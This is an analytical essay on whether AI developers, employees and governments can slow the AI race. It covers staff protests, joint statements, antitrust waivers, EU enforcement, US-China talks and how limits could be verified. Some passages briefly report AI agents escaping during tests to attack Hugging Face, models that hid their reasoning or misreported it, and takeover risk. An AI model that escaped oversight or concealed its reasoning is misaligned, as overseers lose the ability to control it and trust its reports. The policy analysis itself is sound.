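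There is good evidence that the staff caused this decision. Google's managers had defended the contract until the protest, and Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google could also easily afford to give up the contract, which was tiny compared with its advertising business.

The protest did not stop Project Maven. As with George the chemist, others were willing to do the work, and in 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for a Maven system. Google's restraint was temporary. It dismissed about 50 workers in April 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its principles. The employees changed Google's conduct for several years but had much less effect on what the Pentagon could buy.

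### OpenAI's staff against its board

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

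It is unclear whether the board's decision would have slowed AI development. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's later inquiry, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But the board was at least trying to restrain its chief executive, and the staff made that impractical. If the board had held firm, it would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while largely the same people would have continued the work at Microsoft.

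OpenAI's employees were in an unusually good position to threaten to leave together. They could move to the same new employer, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal had put that deal in doubt. Owning shares can discourage a researcher from resigning over safety, but it can also give hundreds of researchers a common interest in the company's growth.

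Employees can use the threat of leaving more easily to prevent a slowdown than to demand one. Those who want to keep building can credibly threaten to do so for a rival, but those who want the whole field to slow down would defeat their purpose by joining a rival that was hurrying. They would have to find a more careful employer or give up the work and its pay.

### A request for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest joint statement by AI employees so far, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its signatories asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that once AI did much of the research, capabilities could grow faster than people could understand or control them.

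The site listed 1,171 names at one point that July. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day after the release, and Notebookcheck counted 1,293 on 30 July. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, reported that the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many were very senior, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki, and their counterparts at Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, a newer laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and then signed the letter demanding his return, also signed.

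Zvi also relayed a count of signatures by company from the evening of the release, with numbers of employees taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 546 | 9.8% |
| **OpenAI** | 350 | 3.3% |
| **Google, including DeepMind** | 199 | 1.9% |

In November 2023, well over 90 percent of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting Altman. The 350 signatures in 2026 came from about one employee in thirty, although the same number of people would have been almost half of the staff in 2023. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI had grown more than tenfold and the 2026 signatures came disproportionately from senior people.

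The signatories asked the government only for the means to slow AI development later, although Gold, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the statement as urging the government to slow it. Zvi admired the statement's wording because people could sign it without agreeing that the time to slow down had come. This probably attracted more signatures, but the statement committed the signatories to very little. Nobody promised to stop work or resign if the government ignored the request.

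The signatories said government help was needed because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took this to mean that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. But being under pressure does not make a laboratory unable to slow down, and the same article reported that OpenAI had just paused some of its own training. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, put it more accurately in a comment published with the statement, writing that no individual actor was "willing" to stop unilaterally.

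People can consistently act together to complain that nobody will act alone. The owners of the polluting fish farms could all refuse to buy a filter and still campaign for a rule requiring one. The statement does show that people at rival companies could agree on a text and publish it before any government had helped them. But they had agreed only on a request, which is much easier than agreeing on a limit to how fast to develop AI. Companies also feared that a joint slowdown would break competition law, while employees who petition the government don't face that danger in the same way.

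John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. This could matter a lot in an assurance game, because Anthropic's researchers learned how many people at OpenAI shared their worries, and the people at OpenAI learned that Anthropic's researchers knew this. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government, and several signatories had the authority to order that work.

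Because these leaders took part, the statement is weaker evidence of workers' power. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Google's staff opposed their managers in 2018, whereas many of the signatories in 2026 were asking for much the same thing as Anthropic had in June.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had been there for four months, and his first shares would have vested two months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That was about when Anthropic went public. Giving up these shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

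In posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, Coxon argued that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but built the technology because they expected nobody else to be responsible. He asked researchers to use the moment to demand different terms rather than accept that it was happening anyway. He was more optimistic than many of his former colleagues about an agreement between American laboratories. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would eventually make it do so.

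Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's account of the danger but stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the two men's choices as different responses to a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone. Hubinger could continue to influence the research, and his warning had authority because he was responsible for the work he described. Coxon gave up that influence but gained the freedom to criticise both companies without answering to either.

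Coxon's announcement drew more than 100 million views in a few days. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's similar post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to timing, because public opinion had turned against data centres during 2026, and partly to people repeating a warning because others were repeating it. Either way, the size of the audience is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right, and the next researcher to resign probably cannot count on the same attention.

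Other employees reacted quickly. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that workers urged executives to pause development, and that one Anthropic employee wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and encouraged people who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay on pacing.

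Most of what the executives said and did had begun before Coxon resigned, so it is hard to conclude that Coxon forced them to act. Altman had told reporters in July that AI development needed pacing. By 1 September Anthropic had disclosed its pause in training. Fortune (2026) reported that it had also cited the July statement, which its leaders and many of its employees had signed, and had promised to say more "in the coming weeks" about its contribution to pacing. The day before Coxon resigned, Pachocki said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

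Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and neither was pressure from staff. Coxon may still have affected the essay's date or tone, since executives may prefer not to credit a former employee's public criticism. But the public record does not show that the resignation changed any company's decision. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not slow the race on its own.

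He may have had more effect on how people received the essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that the resignation helped make concern about AI safety mainstream just before Amodei asked for a slowdown. That would have made a position Amodei already held less politically risky.

### Warnings in November

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether, and others feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, most unnamed, who described systems that hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

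Anonymity protects employees from dismissal, but it gives them less influence than people who sign their names. Outsiders cannot tell how many staff hold a view or whether they would resign over it, and an executive can more easily respond to a newspaper report than to a list of named employees. Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Sworn testimony would give their claims more weight but would reveal who made them.

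Six days later Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay confirmed some of Mills's reporting. Mills's report cannot have caused the delay, because Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the delay in reply to Mills, and the company had disclosed it to investors in October. OpenAI likewise told Mills that it had already adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

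The worries that employees described to Mills may still have influenced these decisions, because the employees had discussed them inside the companies before talking to a reporter. Private persuasion could be the most effective thing employees do, but it leaves outsiders little evidence. Dated records of what staff asked for, and of what managers had already planned, would help show whether employees influenced the decisions.

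### Stopping together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers make a joint threat believable by signing a pledge to stop work on capabilities, which would take effect only if a specified condition was met. If the condition were a minimum number of signatures, no researcher would have to stop alone. Someone willing to stop with 49 colleagues could sign before knowing whether 49 others would.

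Even before it took effect, such a pledge would reveal more than the July statement did, because its signatories would be accepting a personal sacrifice. It could also cover several companies, so that none could replace its missing researchers by hiring from the others. But employers might dismiss people who signed, and the organisers would need a way to check whether researchers had stopped. If American researchers stopped for longer than their companies' lead over China, Chinese developers could move ahead.

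Researchers may also have limited time to use this power. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. If AI takes over most of the research as well, a company could keep working through a walkout that would have stopped it a year earlier. If a pledge takes effect only when AI research is fully automated, its signers might already be easy to replace by then.

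## What governments and regulators can change

Unlike a pledge among researchers, which binds only those who sign it, a law can bind every company in a country, including those that would rather continue development. Complying doesn't put any of them behind the others, but the government may fear that foreign rivals will gain ground while its own companies are delayed.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

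The political scientist Robert Putnam described this double position in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). In what he called a two-level game, a national leader negotiates with other governments while legislators, officials, companies and voters at home decide whether to accept the result. All the agreements that would win enough support at home make up what Putnam called the "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

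The United States and China might, for example, negotiate over how long developers must wait before using a new model in research. If Congress would accept up to 60 days, and China's leaders think that anything under 30 is not worth the trouble of inspections, the two sides could agree on any wait from 30 to 60 days. If lobbying reduces Congress's limit to 20 days, no agreement is possible, even if both presidents would like 45. But a small win-set (the range of agreements that could win approval at home) can also strengthen a negotiator. If Congress would accept no more than 35 days, the American side can truthfully say that 60 is out of the question.

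Putnam also distinguished breaking a promise on purpose from being unable to keep it, which he called involuntary defection. President Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. China might therefore trust an American president and still doubt that the United States would keep the president's promise to pause. If China were 80 percent sure that the president was sincere and 80 percent sure that Congress would go along, it would be only 64 percent confident of an American pause. That is just below the two-thirds confidence needed to make pausing worthwhile in the earlier assurance game.

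An international bargain can also make a domestic policy easier to pass. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Putnam argued that both policies had supporters at home who could not have won without the bargain. An American official who wants mandatory testing might get it more easily if China had accepted it too. But in 2026, fear of China mostly made domestic rules harder to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*.

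### Which part of the race each measure changes

| Measure | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandatory testing** | A careful company no longer loses time to domestic rivals | May miss models that a company uses only internally |
| **Power to block a model** | Early release is no longer available | Officials have to judge the danger correctly and in time |
| **Waiting period before a model helps build its successor** | The whole field slows relative to safety research | Hard to check |
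| **Liability for harm** | Careless development pays less | Works mostly after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it has |
| **Antitrust waiver** | Companies may agree to slow down together | No company has to agree |
| **Chip controls** | The gap between countries grows | May increase enmity |
| **Incident hotline** | Each country learns more about the danger | Each decides what to report |

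In the opening example, a company gave its testers three more months, and a rival five weeks behind released an equally dangerous model first. If the law had required both companies to do the same three months of testing, neither model would have reached the public in that time, and the company would have kept its five-week lead.

A waiting period gives safety research more time to catch up without reducing the reward for being ahead. If the leader finishes a model 30 days before its rival and both must wait 60 days before using their models in research, the leader still starts 30 days earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the extra time can be enough to make joint pacing an equilibrium.

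David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks companies already have enough reason to be careful. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he told them they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. California tested that exposure on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The columnist in The New Indian Express agrees that liability is the right instrument for such attacks, because the agents harmed outsiders whose losses customers would not consider when choosing a product, but he objects that it applies only after the harm is done.

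Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows. If a release has a 1 percent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Liability would hardly matter in a disaster large enough to destroy the courts along with the company. This is an argument for adding rules that apply before a model is trained or released.

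### Permission to slow down together

American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a plain example. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Laboratories that agreed among themselves to slow down for safety would take a real legal risk.

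In his September essay, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let companies agree to limit the rate of progress. Congress could grant one by law. The president may also have some power to act alone, because the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and protects the participants from antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act this way in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

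An antitrust waiver would have to be narrow. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting it. A waiver meant to let AI companies agree to train more slowly could, if badly drafted, also let them agree to spend less on safety.

Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026, so it constrains companies less than their executives sometimes suggest. Sacks told the companies in September to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was right about the law, but he ignored how little time one company's pause can gain when rivals carry on. An antitrust waiver would let companies agree to slow down together, which they cannot safely do without one. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they would still need a court or regulator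 to enforce the agreement, and a company that preferred to race could refuse to sign it.

### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's September essay. He called the danger of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", accused opponents of AI and data centres of a conspiracy that pleased only China, and said strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

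Only the argument about China depends on the position of the United States. The others are the president's beliefs about the danger, the companies and himself, which another president might not share. The change from Biden to Trump comes close to a test of this. Trump revoked Biden's order on safety reporting on his first day in office, when the rivalry with China was much the same as the day before, so the change in policy came mainly from the president and his supporters.

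Trump's government has also exercised some control over AI. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. The government was evidently able to block a model, and at least once it was willing to accept the consequences.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes at length, asks each company for four layers of oversight:

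1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that checks these controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can pass a different test. The accord does commit the companies to meeting regularly to agree on safety standards. Those meetings could make a later law easier to write, and the accord says that "it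 may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Congress has become more likely to do so since the Democrats won both houses in November. They take control in January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Members already have several proposals to work from. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June, in the same week as OpenAI released its own plan for federal rules. In November Amodei proposed that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. The first three would mostly turn the accord's promises into legal duties. The last two would go well beyond the accord,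 and Trump has rejected them most clearly.

### What Europe can enforce

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making duties enforceable. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, wherever the developer has its headquarters, and fine a company solely for refusing a request for information, as The Next Web reported.

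A fine of three percent of a year's turnover equals about 11 days' sales. A company that expected to gain two months of extra sales by skipping a precaution might pay the fine, if it expected nothing worse from the Commission. Losing the European market would be much harder to accept, but the company could still train the model in California and sell it outside Europe.

The first test concerns the summer's attacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, it has only asked them for information. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the attacks, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports. The Act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during tests, before release. Bloomberg's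 sources think the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The dispute matters well beyond this case because, if AI increasingly builds its own successors, much of the race will take place inside laboratories, with models that no customer has used. A law that applied only to products would reach those models too late. The Act goes somewhat further. According to the European Commission's guidance, companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

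Enforcement also requires enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget of the European Commission's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can get some help from people who work with developers, who can report violations through a secure tool described in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An anonymous warning is more useful to the office than to a newspaper, because officials can demand the documents that would confirm it.

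The European Commission may have to weigh the safety of a model against the risk of a trade dispute that has little to do with AI. Trump has accused Europe of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to raise tensions.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Amodei's essay paired cooperation on pacing with chip restrictions, and China's first public response to it was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what safety cooperation would look like from Beijing's side if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

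Chip controls may give American developers more time to be careful, while safety talks are meant to reduce enmity and improve information. But the controls can undo what the talks achieve. In Putnam's terms, they probably shrink China's win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, because Chinese officials who favour safety limits have to answer the charge that they are helping an opponent hold their country back. An offer to relax some controls in return for inspections might enlarge the win-set, but would lose support in Congress.

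The two presidents nevertheless made a small agreement at their September summit in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the Chinese text has the same two commitments but uses "AI" throughout. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also mentions an exchange of views and a channel, but no limit on what either country may build.

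Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to use their November dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly explained how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel, or what would follow an alert.

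The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in August 1963, was meant to keep a misunderstanding from starting a war. It did not limit either side's weapons. A similar channel for AI incidents could serve the same purpose if, for example, AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese bank and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. The channel might also affect the race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and honest reports of near-disasters could make it more afraid. But a government that fears looking weak has a reason to report as few as possible.

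Neither president has shown much interest in going further. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi Jinping was more guarded, saying that AI must always remain under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump conceded that AI had "some bad elements" but opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In 2026 both governments could accept an exchange of information, but the American government could not accept a limit on speed.

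On 9 November six governments, including those of France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### What an inspector could see

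Even if the two governments wanted a limit, each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Verification is probably the greatest obstacle to such an agreement.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from small earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Both countries then moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not end the arms race.

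AI development is even harder to monitor from a distance. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan for cooperation with China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT missile agreements. The newspaper's columnist objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions. SALT had a milder version of this problem, because the first agreement froze only the number of missile launchers, and the United States and the Soviet Union fitted more warheads to each missile.

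Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for governments to check how developers train large models. It relies on the fact that a model's weights change during training but stay the same while the model serves customers. Advanced chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they held, and developers would keep records proving how they had produced those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips.

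The sample can be small. If a developer secretly used 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who examined 50 chips at random would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If the secret run used only 1,000 chips, the same sample would have about a 40 percent chance of including one, and inspectors would need to examine around 460 chips for a 99 percent chance. The method is therefore best at catching large runs, and it becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

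Verification through snapshots of a model's weights also requires both governments to admit inspectors, or at least to hand over chips. The Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on inspections in 1963. Snapshots also would not verify every kind of limit. A finished model that is designing its successor has fixed weights, just like one that serves customers, so snapshots would not reveal whether a company had broken a waiting period. To check that, inspectors would have to see what the model was working on, which is what companies and governments are least willing to show. Evaluators inside American companies might be able to do this under American law. Between the United States and China, a limit on very large training runs looks much more feasible than a limit on how AI contributes to research.

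### Who writes the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not let any new company onto the main routes since 1938. Each customer lost only a little and so had little reason to fight this, while the established airlines gained a great deal.

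Sacks brought the same charge of "regulatory capture" against Amodei. A compliance programme costing $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 billion, but half the revenue of a newcomer with sales of $100 million. A rule requiring a particular certificate for models with certain abilities could therefore protect the companies that already had one. Karpf complains that embedded evaluators lack the legal authority of bank supervisors, which points to another form of capture, in which companies choose and admit the people who check them.

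The critics could cite a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and it would not have required evaluators to have a licence. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic then called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

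The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March is some evidence against the claim that the company has captured the government. As The New Indian Express remarks, companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. That argument holds for the Pentagon, but a company can be out of favour with one department and still influence a law.

An industry can also obtain an absence of rules. The New Indian Express reports that a plan for an industry self-regulator failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company called Trump to say that it would entrench the three leading labs. They may have been right about the plan, but its failure also suited their own commercial interests. Stigler's theory gives no reason to think that lobbying influences decisions against regulation any less than decisions for it.

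The effect on newcomers also depends on the rule. A costly licence for every developer would favour large companies, whereas a ceiling on capability would stop the leaders first and let others catch up. A waiting period that covered only the most capable models would not affect most newcomers. Legislators can further limit regulatory capture by having the government appoint and pay the examiners, as it does for banks, and by giving examiners the right to enter without the company's consent. The examiners would still need the companies' help to work out what to test for, since few people outside the laboratories have used the models.

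## What each view recommends

Whether Congress should impose such rules, and whether a company should slow down before Congress acts, depends partly on how much of the race anyone can change. People who disagree about that usually give different advice, but less of that advice follows from their explanation of the race than they tend to assume.

### If position decides

If anyone else running Anthropic or the United States would hurry just as much as the current leader, then appealing to conscience or replacing leaders would not slow the race. An actor could still try to win, or to change everyone's payoffs through a law, a treaty or a promise to share the prize.

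The structural view alone doesn't determine which of these to choose. Two American officials could both believe that any government in their country's position would race, yet recommend different policies because they disagree about how long a treaty would take. One expects superintelligence in three years and thinks a treaty would take ten, so he wants to win the race. The other thinks a treaty would take two years and wants to start negotiating. They might also disagree about the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing, and the risk of losing control is very low, both sides prefer a race to a joint pause. An official who believed both conditions held would not want a treaty even if it were easy to get.

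Threats can change payoffs too. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. They call this mutually assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might buy time, but they are unsure whether it would be safer than a race. The strategy could escalate to nuclear war, and it works only if governments already believe their rivals would carry out the threat. Better algorithms would also eventually let developers do without the large data centres that rivals could strike.

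### If actors decide

Someone who thinks the race depends on the people in charge will try to persuade them, refuse to work for them, replace them, or change what others admire them for. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), suggests judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether they arrive on time and don't crash. If investors and recruits adopted that standard, a delayed model would look less like a failure.

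The public may not need much persuading. In a Pew poll from February 2026, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Getting companies and governments to act on that opinion is harder.

Replacing leaders has a mixed record. American policy on safety reporting changed the day Trump replaced Biden, but OpenAI's board removed Altman for only five days. Campaigners may also spend years getting a careful person to the top, only to find that the position makes that person act as the last leader did. Before they start, they should ask how many of the people who could plausibly get the job would do it differently, which is the question behind the substitution test.

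### If structure narrows choice

On the intermediate view, actors should use what freedom they have to gain more. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI hardware, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, invest in ways to monitor chips, find out what laboratories' internal systems can do, and talk to China. These measures keep open the option of limiting development later, without halting it now. A government that decided in 2030 that it needed a limit could not enforce it without knowing where the chips were.

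A state can do some of this without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. A state would also have less to fear from coming second if it believed that the winner would not use a decisive advantage to overpower it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries of this. The paper finds this hard if they are sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it, but much more promising if they are uncertain.

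*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that companies start by disclosing their governance arrangements, which a laboratory could do alone, without revealing its capabilities or promising to slow down. Disclosure would bring some administrative work and scrutiny, but it would not put the laboratory behind its competitors. It would not slow the race either, so its value depends on whether harder steps follow.

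### The case for racing to win

*Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing before attacking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute four assumptions to people who want their country to race:

1. Someone could build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
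4. A rival is already racing or is likely to.

Supporters of racing can add that AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, so having it early is better. They can also argue that safety researchers need powerful systems to study and to help with their research, and that self-improving AI could soon make a decisive advantage possible.

Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that a project that looks worthwhile in isolation may not be worthwhile once rivals respond. An American drive for domination might provoke China into a race, or an attack, that it would otherwise have avoided. In addition to these assumptions, supporters therefore have to show that racing is still the best option after China reacts.

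Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first argue that racing is too dangerous even if the four assumptions are true. They list five kinds of catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, accumulating smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the first. If each had an independent 3 percent chance, the total risk would be about 14 percent, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 11 percent. Treaties, laws and institutions would have to deal with much of the remaining risk, and speeding up AI research does not speed them up to the same degree.

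They also answer the argument that safety research needs frontier systems. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. And a test that finds a system dangerous is of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping.

They then question whether a lead would give a country a decisive advantage. A country might dominate a rival fifteen steps behind but not one only a step behind, and big leads are hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data centre. Mateusz adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still failed to impose its will on them.

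At each stage Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the payoffs. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0 throughout. The last column follows from their numbers:

| Payoffs after each stage | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | How sure of the rival's restraint a country must be before holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As supporters of racing see them** | 3 | 4 | 2 | Never better |
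| **With the added dangers** | 3 | 4 | 1 | Never better |
| **With a less decisive advantage** | 3 | 3 | 1 | Never better, equal if certain |
| **With the benefits of cooperation and deterrence** | 5 | 3 | 1 | More than one-third |

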